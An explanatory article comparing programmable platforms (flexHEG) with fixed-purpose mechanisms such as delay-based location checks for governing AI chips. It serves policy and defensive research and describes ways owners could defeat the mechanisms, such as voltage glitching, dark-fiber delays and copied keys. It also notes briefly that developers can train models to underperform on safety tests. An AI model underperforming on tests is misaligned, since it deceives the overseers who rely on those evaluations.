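# Programmable Platforms or Fixed-Purpose Mechanisms for Governing AI Chips

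## What is the choice between a programmable platform and a fixed-purpose mechanism?

A chip governance mechanism is a feature in, or attached to, an AI chip that proves facts about the chip's use or restricts that use. Governments and researchers have proposed such mechanisms to catch smuggled hardware and to let rival states check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The proposals differ in how much the mechanism can change after the chip leaves the factory. A fixed-purpose mechanism does one job, such as confirming that a chip is still in the country its seller shipped it to. A programmable platform is a secure base that can apply different rules over time, so hardware sold today could check compliance with a rule written later.

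Both ideas are recent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a flexible platform for them, with export control as the first use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the most detailed proposal for a programmable platform, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The US Congress took up the narrower idea of a fixed-purpose mechanism. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. By mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

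### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series are leading examples. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. An Nvidia H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

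Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features. Chip design is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity by value in 2025. A government that wants a feature in almost every advanced chip therefore needs to persuade or compel only a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that, because there are so few plants, a monitoring body could track each chip from fabrication to installation, and governments could halt production in the worst case.

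Ordinary export controls act mainly at the point of sale, but chips can change hands afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Much of the appeal of a feature inside the chip is that it could keep working after the sale.

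The leverage is limited in reach and may not last. An American requirement has little hold over Huawei's Ascend chips, roughly 6% of the 2025 total, because they come from a separate manufacturing chain. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build the full set of protections, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Ansari worries that manufacturing may not stay this concentrated for much longer than that.

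### Verification and enforcement

Verification proves what a chip did, while enforcement stops it from doing something. In its basic form, the location check that Congress is considering is a verification tool. If it shows that a chip is in the wrong country, the chip keeps running, but an investigator has a lead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) states that methods like this detect violations and need investigations and penalties behind them. An operating license, which is a signed permission that expires, is an enforcement tool because the chip stops or slows down without it.

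Petrie and Aarne (2025) illustrate this gap in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. Software there can produce a hard-to-fake record of how a developer trained a model. But the owner can also run different software on the same chip and produce no record. The record is good evidence about the work it covers, but it doesn't restrict other work on the chip.

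Verification and enforcement can also work together. For example, an authority could issue each new license only if there is evidence that the chip's recent use complied with the rules. Fixed-purpose and programmable mechanisms can each serve either function, so choosing between them does not determine whether the chip will report violations or prevent them.

### The security parts that every proposal uses

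Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device. Unlike ordinary software, it needs an authorized signature before a well-designed device will accept it. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. A routine called secure boot makes this check whenever the device starts. Rollback protection keeps a version number in secure memory so that an owner cannot reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. These protections can fail against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a device without defenses against such glitches, the check can wrongly pass.

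Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. On Nvidia's H100, it starts from a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip. Secure boot checks the firmware, the chip signs a report on its own state, and a verifier checks the report against the expected values. Nvidia now offers data-center operators an attestation service for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, to confirm that a GPU is genuine and its configuration unaltered. Writers on chip governance define attestation differently. Avellar and Grunewald mean only that a chip proves which chip it is, while CNAS includes claims about the software the chip is running. Verifying a claim about the size of a training run takes much more than proof of identity, which is nearly enough for a location check.

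Defending against physical attacks requires physical protection, usually a casing called a secure enclosure. *Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a mark an inspector can find later; seals and cameras can provide it. *Tamper response* means that the device reacts on its own. For instance, cutting a conductive mesh in the casing changes the mesh's electrical properties, which triggers the device to erase its secret keys or destroy the chip. For Petrie and Aarne, the choice depends on the verifier's purpose. Tamper evidence is enough if the verifier only wants to know what happened. A guarantee about future use requires tamper response, because an owner who no longer fears discovery could open the casing, disable the check and keep using the chip.

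The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a location check, it includes the memory that holds the chip's key, the code that signs the reply, and the servers that time the reply, since anyone who controls those servers can fake the measurement. For a processor that checks rules about training, the base also includes the processor's clock, the code for each rule, and the channel through which the processor monitors the AI chip's work.

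### One example of each kind

The location check is the standard example of a fixed-purpose mechanism. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

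The Chip Security Act fixes the purpose of a chip security mechanism but leaves the technique open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version, which calls for reliable verification of whether a product has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". That version defines a chip security mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, even periodic on-site audits.

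The guarantee processor in flexHEG is an example of a programmable platform. It is an auxiliary processor that sits beside the AI chip, observes its work and checks whether that work follows rules. Its designers did not build it around any particular rule. Petrie and colleagues say it could be used to check a chip's location, limit the computation that goes into training a model, or require certain safety tests during training. Each rule would come as a policy module, which is replaceable software that states and checks the rule. A set of modules makes up a ruleset.

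### Degrees of programmability

Many designs are possible between these two examples. The five degrees below are one way to divide the range of options. They are not an established standard, and real designs span more than one degree.

When a circuit's function is fixed in silicon, no later message can change it. James Petrie's design for embedded off-switches, as Ansari describes it, comes close to this. Thousands of small blocks across the chip, each of about 40,000 transistors, check license signatures against a public key written into read-only memory at the factory. When a block's usage allowance runs out, it halts the logic it controls. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Enforcing a different kind of rule would require a new chip.

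A device with a **fixed function and adjustable signed settings** always does the same job, but it reads a number or a list from a small file and accepts a new file only if it has the right signature. For a location check, the file might hold the longest permitted delay. The designer can set the allowed range of values in advance, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change within that range could need fewer approvals than a change to the whole system.

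**Replaceable firmware** allows the job itself to change, within the limits of what the existing hardware can observe and control. Avellar and Grunewald's location check belongs in this category because the chip maker would deliver it as a firmware update. The label "fixed-purpose" is therefore a little awkward, since the mechanism does one job but whoever holds the signing key could later install something else. The hardware fixes the purpose only when the function is built into silicon, so on a chip with replaceable firmware the purpose depends on what the maker built and what the law allows.

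A **general-purpose rule checker** is a processor that designers give access to workload data, an accurate clock and some control over the AI chip before they know which rules it will run. The guarantee processor is the main example. This approach is hard to separate from ordinary firmware, because Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, some with access to the entire GPU, and Petrie and Aarne consider repurposing such cores as guarantee processors.

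**A checker could allow changes to its own rules for accepting updates.** Suppose a device accepts a new ruleset when three of five named governments sign it. If the same three signatures are enough to change the procedure, those three governments could remove the other two from the list, or raise the threshold to five, giving every member a veto. A designer could prevent this with a bottom layer that no update can change. The original flexHEG concept, by David Dalrymple, relied on such restrictions to ensure that no future ruleset could require a device to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible in early versions. The permanent layer would have to be right the first time, and its designers would have to define concepts as hard to pin down as "adding a backdoor" in a formal language.

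### Who may change the rules

How much of a mechanism can change does not determine who may change it. The update authority is the party or group whose signatures a device requires before it accepts new rules. For firmware on today's chips, this is normally the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues describe a range of possible authorities, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

Sharing this authority is technically fairly simple. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the device computes a short digital fingerprint of the proposed update and checks each attached signature against its list of *n* authorized signers. It ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and it accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. When *k* and *n* are both one, a single manufacturer decides, which is the familiar arrangement.

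Almost any degree of programmability can be combined with almost any arrangement of authority over the chip. For example, a guarantee processor whose owner alone sets the rules is highly programmable but gives no government new power. A company might use one to prove claims to its customers. An off-switch built into the silicon is barely programmable, yet whoever issues its licenses decides at each renewal whether the chip keeps working.

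Even after an update is approved, a chip's owner can leave it uninstalled. This does little harm to verification, because the attestation shows which set of rules the device was running. It is a bigger problem for enforcement, for which Petrie and Aarne propose operating licenses that specify a minimum version of the rules, so that a chip with an outdated version eventually stops working. If licenses last three months, an owner can delay a new rule for about that long.

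### Four grounds of comparison

Adaptability is how far a mechanism can adjust to changes in AI technology, or in the terms of an agreement, without new hardware. Security is how hard it is for the inspected party (the owner or state whose chips are inspected) or an outsider to defeat or misuse the mechanism. Mission creep is the use of a mechanism for purposes beyond those people accepted it for. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that hardware for monitoring the largest AI developers could also be used to surveil individuals with legitimate uses. Acceptability is whether chip makers, chip owners and inspected states would agree to have the mechanism in their machines.

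## How does a programmable platform work?

FlexHEG began as a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), which sets two requirements. First, nobody should be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the chip, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, because legal penalties come too late if the violation is itself a catastrophe. Second, the people who make the rules should be able to change them as freely as possible without new hardware, because nobody can predict which rules will make sense in a few years. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed this last point in an interim report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

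The resulting design has three main parts: a guarantee processor that runs the rules, a secure enclosure that keeps the owner's tools away from it, and an interlock that places the processor in the path of the AI chip's data.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor, which the 2024 documents call the secure processor, is a small general-purpose computer with its own secret key, clock and source of random numbers. It takes measurements from the AI chip, runs a policy module on them and signs the result. For example, Petrie and colleagues describe how a module could reduce a detailed record of a training run to the single statement that the run used fewer than a given number of operations, so the verifier would learn nothing else about the model.

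Petrie and Aarne list five things the processor could measure: the contents of the AI chip's memory, the instructions that reach it, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power draw. These measurements differ a lot in how much they reveal and how easily an owner could fake them. Memory could show a model's architecture. The instructions are good evidence only if the chip carries out the ones it receives. Power draw is a crude signal, but falsifying it takes physical changes to the machine. A module that uses several measurements is harder to fool, because the owner would have to make all the faked ones consistent with each other.

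The guarantee processor can be far slower than the AI chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one streaming multiprocessor, the block of arithmetic units that repeats across an Nvidia chip. A Blackwell chip has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor needs about half a percent of the chip's computing power. That is enough to redo a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. The processor could be a separate chip, a block on the AI chip, or an existing component with new firmware, although outsiders would find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to audit.

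### The secure enclosure

An owner who could reach the wiring could feed the guarantee processor false measurements, so the enclosure has to surround the processor, the AI chip and its memory. Manufacturers have put cryptographic processors in tamper-sensing casings for decades, but AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which has to pass through the same walls that block probes. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that if the wall were two centimeters of copper pressed against a 700-watt chip, the chip would run about 42°C hotter than the wall's outer surface. Their other ideas include a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat across the boundary, and walls of metallized foam that let air through but leave no straight path for a probe.

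An enclosure could hold one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. A bigger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, but an attacker who breaks into a rack-sized one gains every chip inside. Chips also fail, and ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the system can survive a few failures. That would be simpler in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips around a central set of switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one dead device disrupts the routing.

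For rules that must hold in the future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider three methods:

- Capacitors could discharge into the chip at a voltage its circuits cannot survive. This needs only simple additions to existing boards.
- Antifuses are tiny one-way switches, and designers could scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip. They would be very effective, but they have to be part of the chip's design from the start.
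- A layer of nanothermite, a reactive material, could burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental choice.

The sensors must also keep working while a chip is unplugged or in transit, so the design includes a battery. The August memo suggests a fail-safe that would destroy the chip if it lost power. This would prevent an attacker from disabling the sensors by cutting the power, but a flat battery would also destroy the owner's chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

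### The interlock and the network card

Nearly all AI work is matrix multiplication, so it is hard to tell from a single chip whether it is part of a giant training run or doing something harmless. The data flowing between chips reveals much more. An interlock is a component on the only route into and out of the AI chip, where the guarantee processor can read traffic and, if a rule requires it, block it. The readings are hard to fake because the chip needs the data to do its work. The chip can also remain a black box, so its designer has less to disclose about how it works inside.

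Interlocks on different chips need a secure way to talk to each other. Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list.
3. It generates a fresh session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each recipient, and sends it.
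4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

A chip outside the declared group receives only unreadable data, so the same protocol can restrict a job to a fixed set of chips. The key lookup in step 2 can work in two ways, with quite different political effects. If each device stores its own table of keys, nobody outside the data center learns anything. If devices must request keys from an external body, that body learns the configuration of every cluster before work begins and can refuse permission.

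An interlock can sit at several points, and the closer it is to the arithmetic units, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne give rough figures for an H100. The chip moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighboring chips, and 128 gigabytes a second over its route to the wider network. Encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11% as much computation as the chip can perform, compared with about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network route.

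Those numbers are a reason to use the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Modern cards contain programmable processors, can read the AI chip's memory directly, and can already encrypt passing traffic at up to 100 gigabytes a second. Most usefully, they are replaceable. Amazon fits its own cards to NVL72 systems, which suggests that another company could add a flexHEG card without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon's Nitro system also uses its cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines, a commercial precedent for trusting this component.

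An interlock on the network card has the drawback of treating a whole server or rack as one unit, because chips that share an NVLink connection exchange data without using the card. The guarantee processor has to read the chips' memory to monitor activity within that unit, and a sophisticated owner may be able to fake those reads. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and procedures, which they could replace only at some cost.

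### What the policy modules could check

Petrie and colleagues list many rules and claims that a flexHEG could support, but they call these rough sketches and are not sure all of them are feasible. The table gives the main kinds.

| Rule or claim | What the guarantee processors would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computation | Count the operations behind each result and block any step that would pass the limit | Developers can combine several smaller models into one system |
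| Limits on training data | Count the data, or match its digital fingerprints against audited datasets | Private audits of the data need new protocols |
| Required safety tests | Run set tests during training and halt if a score crosses a line | Developers can train a model to underperform on tests |
| Approved training methods | Search the record of a run for signs of, say, reinforcement learning | Knowing the method reveals little yet about whether a model is safe |
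| Controlled deployment | Encrypt a finished model so that only approved chips, with set safeguards, can run it | A model that once leaves unencrypted is out of reach |
| Location | Time the replies from a trusted landmark | Whoever runs the landmarks can abuse them |
| Operating license | Block some or all work without a current signed permission | The issuer gains an off-switch |

A platform could also help prove that something did not happen. For example, a developer that wants to show it has trained no model above some size could produce signed records of every job in its data centers. The records would need to show that no job was part of such a training run and that the jobs add up to the full capacity of the chips. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It works only if the verifier is confident that there are no other chips.

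No module can determine, for example, whether a company that uses AI to find flaws in software intends to fix them or exploit them, because the computation is the same in both cases.

### How a module reaches a verdict

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to turn measurements into a yes-or-no answer. The simplest is to keep logs for human auditors. The device stores fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer later supplies the matching memory contents, along with the code and data that show how the chip got from each memory state to the next. This method is relatively easy to build but exposes a lot of proprietary detail.

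Automatic scanning avoids that exposure. The module classifies the job from power use, communication patterns and similar signs. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but the classifier will sometimes be wrong, and a determined owner could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally might do the classifying, and that it could recheck old logs each time it improves. An owner hiding a violation would then have to evade future versions as well.

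In a third method, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor checks a sample and assembles the declarations into a compute graph, a map of which calculations and data produced each result. Alternatively, the platform could let developers use the chip only through a programming framework that leaves out forbidden operations, which makes checking easy but forces developers to change how they work. Petrie and Aarne recommend declaration for ambitious research because it protects secrets better than audits do and is harder to fool than scanning, though it also needs the most development.

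Declaration is hard to scale. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that describing one chip's work takes 10 kilobytes a second. If each of 100,000 chips kept a copy of the whole graph, every copy would grow by a gigabyte a second. With a million chips, the rate would exceed what a solid-state drive can write. A practical module therefore has to condense the record as it runs, keeping only the information needed to apply its own rule. Counting computation is one of the few cases where Petrie and Aarne show how to do this.

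### A worked example: counting computation across many chips

Regulators have used the number of operations in a training run as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. These operations, known as FLOPs, are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Counting them on one chip is fairly easy, but a large run spreads the work over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The obvious method is for each chip to keep a running total and send it along with its results, but this fails because it can count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. Chip A then adds the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, even though the 3,000 already includes those 2,000 operations.

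Their solution is to keep a separate count for every source.

| Step | Single running total | Log by source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B: 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = **5,000** | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, sum **3,000** |

The merging rule is simple. If A's log has a count L(s) for a source s, and a message arrives with a count M(s) for the same source, then A keeps the larger of the two. The total is the sum over all sources. Taking the larger number is safe because a source's count only ever goes up, so the higher figure already includes the lower one. (Some distributed databases count events in the same way.)

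The full procedure starts by restarting every chip to clear any data left in memory. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets its counter to zero. From then on, it attaches its entire log to the front of everything it sends and merges the log from everything it receives into its own. An entry takes 16 bytes for the ID and 12 for the count, so a log with a million sources is about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange, but it would add heavy overhead to short, frequent messages. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of chips to reduce this overhead.

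A developer could still try to launder computation by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose two defenses. The interlock could record a fingerprint of all incoming data, and an auditor could later confirm that people made the data with that fingerprint. Or the platform could accept only data that is demonstrably old, for instance because its fingerprint appeared on a public blockchain months before. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a required delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs together.

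The final number estimates all the work that *could* have influenced a result. It can be too high, because a chip that receives one small message from an unrelated job takes on that job's whole count. It also misses work that leads to no message. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning examples, which could be a substantial omission when developers generate many attempts and keep only the best. The procedure also assumes that each interlock has a correct count for its own chip, which has to come from performance counters, the instructions or the power draw.

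Given the count, enforcing a limit takes little extra logic. Before the chip merges two results, the guarantee processor adds up their combined log and blocks the merge if the total is over the limit. The limit applies to each connected piece of work, so a developer could stay under it by training several specialist models separately and routing each question to the right one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround.

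### How the rules change

The chip receives a new policy module as an update that at least *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed. Shared signing is most useful between states, where Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the platform to have its most distinctive advantages (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

Suppose seven governments share control of the counting module. They might require six signatures to replace it, but only four to change its limit within an agreed range. They could also sign an update that changes the list of signers. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) explained that this would let one government, or a few, start the system and later bring in others without making new chips.

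If the platform is used only for verification, owners can install updates when they like. A verifier who wants proof under the new rules won't accept an old certificate, so owners have a reason to update.

The platform enforces the update through operating licenses that carry a minimum version number. The chip stops working when licenses stop arriving, so an owner can't avoid the update by disconnecting it from the internet. An operator can still comply in an isolated data center by carrying licenses in by hand.

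Timekeeping is a weak point in this scheme. Without a trustworthy clock, a guarantee processor could count the chip's working cycles, but an owner could then leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. Dalrymple wants licenses updated perhaps every ten minutes instead of every three months, so that authorities could respond to an emergency. Delivering licenses by hand that often would be impractical, so he would broadcast the updates through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to flow only inward, to keep anyone from using the connection to extract data.

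Licenses also let the signers stop the chips by doing nothing. If the governments in the example stopped cooperating and could not gather enough signatures for the next license, every chip would halt or drop to any fallback the designers had allowed. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues left several related problems for further research, including faulty updates and stolen or lost signing keys.

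Petrie and colleagues describe an option in between, which they call a binding commitment. The owner chooses a ruleset and locks it in for a fixed period. Even the owner can't remove it during that period, and other parties can verify the lock. Two rival states could each bind their own chips on condition that the other does the same. If both promised to renew well before the period ran out, a missed renewal would serve as a warning.

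### The original vision and the revised one

In Dalrymple's original vision, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, the device would check all the rules itself and report nothing. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Governments could trust the device to enforce the rules because its software would have no bugs and its casing would resist any attack, and owners could count on their privacy because the limits on updates would be permanent. The August memo therefore promised that chip registries, location tracking and human inspections would be unnecessary.

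Dalrymple's talk describes this as a division of trust. The owner should be able to trust the device to keep data secret and unaltered, whatever later updates contain, and the authority should be able to trust it to prevent forbidden computations, whatever the owner does. Even a location rule could work this way. The chip would receive signed satellite broadcasts through a data diode and confirm its own position without revealing it to anyone.

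The April 2025 reports use a looser definition. The overview, which Dalrymple co-authored, concludes that key parts of his original vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A flexHEG should still be transparent and updateable, and its basic functions should still work without contacting an authority. But owners may now send some information to a verifier, by choice or because a government requires it. A flexHEG can be configured to enforce rules on the device or purely for verification.

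Petrie and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Malicious intent can't be observed on a chip, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a machine to check them when the chip's owner is trying to cheat. People have to make the decisions the device can't, and they need information to do so. The original vision also requires near-perfect confidence in the checks, the update process and the casing before the technology is widely used. Early versions would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a registry of who owns the chips and where they are. These requirements contradict the memo's promise on almost every point.

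The remaining reasons concern the power to make rules. States might see internationally imposed rules as a violation of their sovereignty. The promise of privacy also depends on permanent limits on updates, which early versions would probably lack. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original may be to use the devices for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and leave out forced updates.

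Some of these objections could weaken as years of use build confidence in the casing and the software, and inspections might then become rarer. The objection about intent will remain, because no amount of engineering will let a chip detect what its owner intends to do with an answer.

### What developers have built and funded

The memo's goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept was already under way when the interim report came out in August 2024. It used off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software, and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use from outside. This is still far from an interlock, because power measurements alone can show only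 the general character of the chip's work.

Other work has focused on single components. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk given that August, reported tests of a tamper response meant to destroy an Nvidia P100, an older data-center chip. Some arrangements pulverized the chip and others left it intact. The tests covered only the destruction, leaving its connection to a tamper sensor for later work.

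Most of the known money has come from philanthropy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $4.1 million. The investor Jaan Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson the rest. The largest amounts were for Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects on security layers and standards) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). Four American universities were to receive about $1 million in total, and the company TamperSec $461,000. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers another $2 million to $10 million across the whole field, and the projects it seeks include a research organization dedicated to building flexHEGs.

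Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version compatible with leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop, so the 2024 round covers less than half of the low estimate. Their plan has four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, accurate compute graphs and automatic checks on those graphs. They estimate that the projects would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, not including the work of combining the parts. They are most unsure about combining them, because fitting the system to new chips and real training jobs at short notice may require the chip designers' help. In that case, deployment would have to wait for a new generation of hardware.

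Some researchers are trying to do without a trusted processor. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking whether a cluster has run undeclared work by examining the data that enters and leaves it.

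## How do fixed-purpose mechanisms work?

A fixed-purpose mechanism avoids much of the difficulty of building a flexHEG because it doesn't evaluate what a chip is computing. Researchers have worked out three in some detail. Location verification measures how far a chip can be from a known server. Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. The "fixed set" lets chips exchange data at full speed only within a preset group, which limits the size of a cluster.

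### Location verification by signal delay

A chip's owner controls the building it sits in, so they can defeat satellite positioning by feeding the receiver a false signal. Faking GPS can cost as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Satellite signals also may not reach inside a data center. Positioning from cell towers or wifi routers is accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in good conditions, but it relies on insecure public infrastructure and would typically need an antenna on the chip. Locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise. IAPS still prefers it because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than is physically possible.

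A landmark (a secured server at a known place) sends the chip an unpredictable number and times the signed reply. The verifier converts each reply time into a maximum distance and draws a circle of that radius around the landmark. If several landmarks test the same chip, the chip must be where their circles overlap. A working system also needs a registry that lists each chip's public key, owner and declared location.

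Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal has to go out and come back, a 1-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 100 kilometers of the landmark.

| Round trip | Maximum distance over fiber | Maximum distance at light's speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
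| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

No equipment can beat the vacuum figures. The fiber figures depend on the signal travelling through ordinary cable, which is a reasonable assumption about a smuggler but a less safe one about a government that could build a chain of radio links.

An owner might declare that a chip is in Tokyo when it is really in Shanghai, about 1,760 kilometers away. A signal's round trip between a Tokyo landmark and the chip would take at least 17.6 milliseconds over fiber, and 11.7 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A round-trip limit of 10 milliseconds would rule out Shanghai, and a chip in Tokyo should meet it easily.

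Location is harder to prove near some other borders. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 140 kilometers from China. A landmark there could in principle get an answer from a data center across town in a small fraction of a millisecond, and the circle would lie well inside Vietnam. But cables take detours, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these delays add 2 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows to more than 200 kilometers and the circle includes part of China, so the check no longer proves that the chip is in Vietnam. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the queueing delay but not the delay from detours or signing.

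IAPS puts the precision of delay methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, gives a best case of about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back over fiber. Precision of 20 miles is usually enough to determine which country a chip is in, but not to reliably distinguish neighboring data centers.

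#### What could fool the check

A short reply delay can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a long delay can't prove that it is far away, because a nearby chip on a bad connection also replies slowly. An honest owner therefore has to show that the chip is somewhere permitted. If the owner can't show this, or the chip stops replying, the verifier has a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

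Typical delays can give a more precise estimate of a chip's distance than physical limits do, but a smuggler can make that estimate wrong. Suppose that a reply from 500 kilometers away usually takes 15 milliseconds on the public internet. A verifier relying on that figure would place any chip that answers in 15 milliseconds about 500 kilometers away. But a smuggler could lease dark fiber, which is cable that carries no other traffic, and get the same delay from a chip more than twice as far away. IAPS warns about this attack. It distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has unsolved difficulties, and showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS thinks the narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

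The check also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If a smuggler put a relay next to the Tokyo landmark, the relay would have to get each signature from the chip in Shanghai, and the delay would show. But with a copy of the key, an ordinary computer in Tokyo could answer every challenge correctly and on time while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware, which would leave no key to steal. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

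Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there will pass the check.

#### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, which includes both GPS and delay checks. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks meet all four criteria. The others all fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

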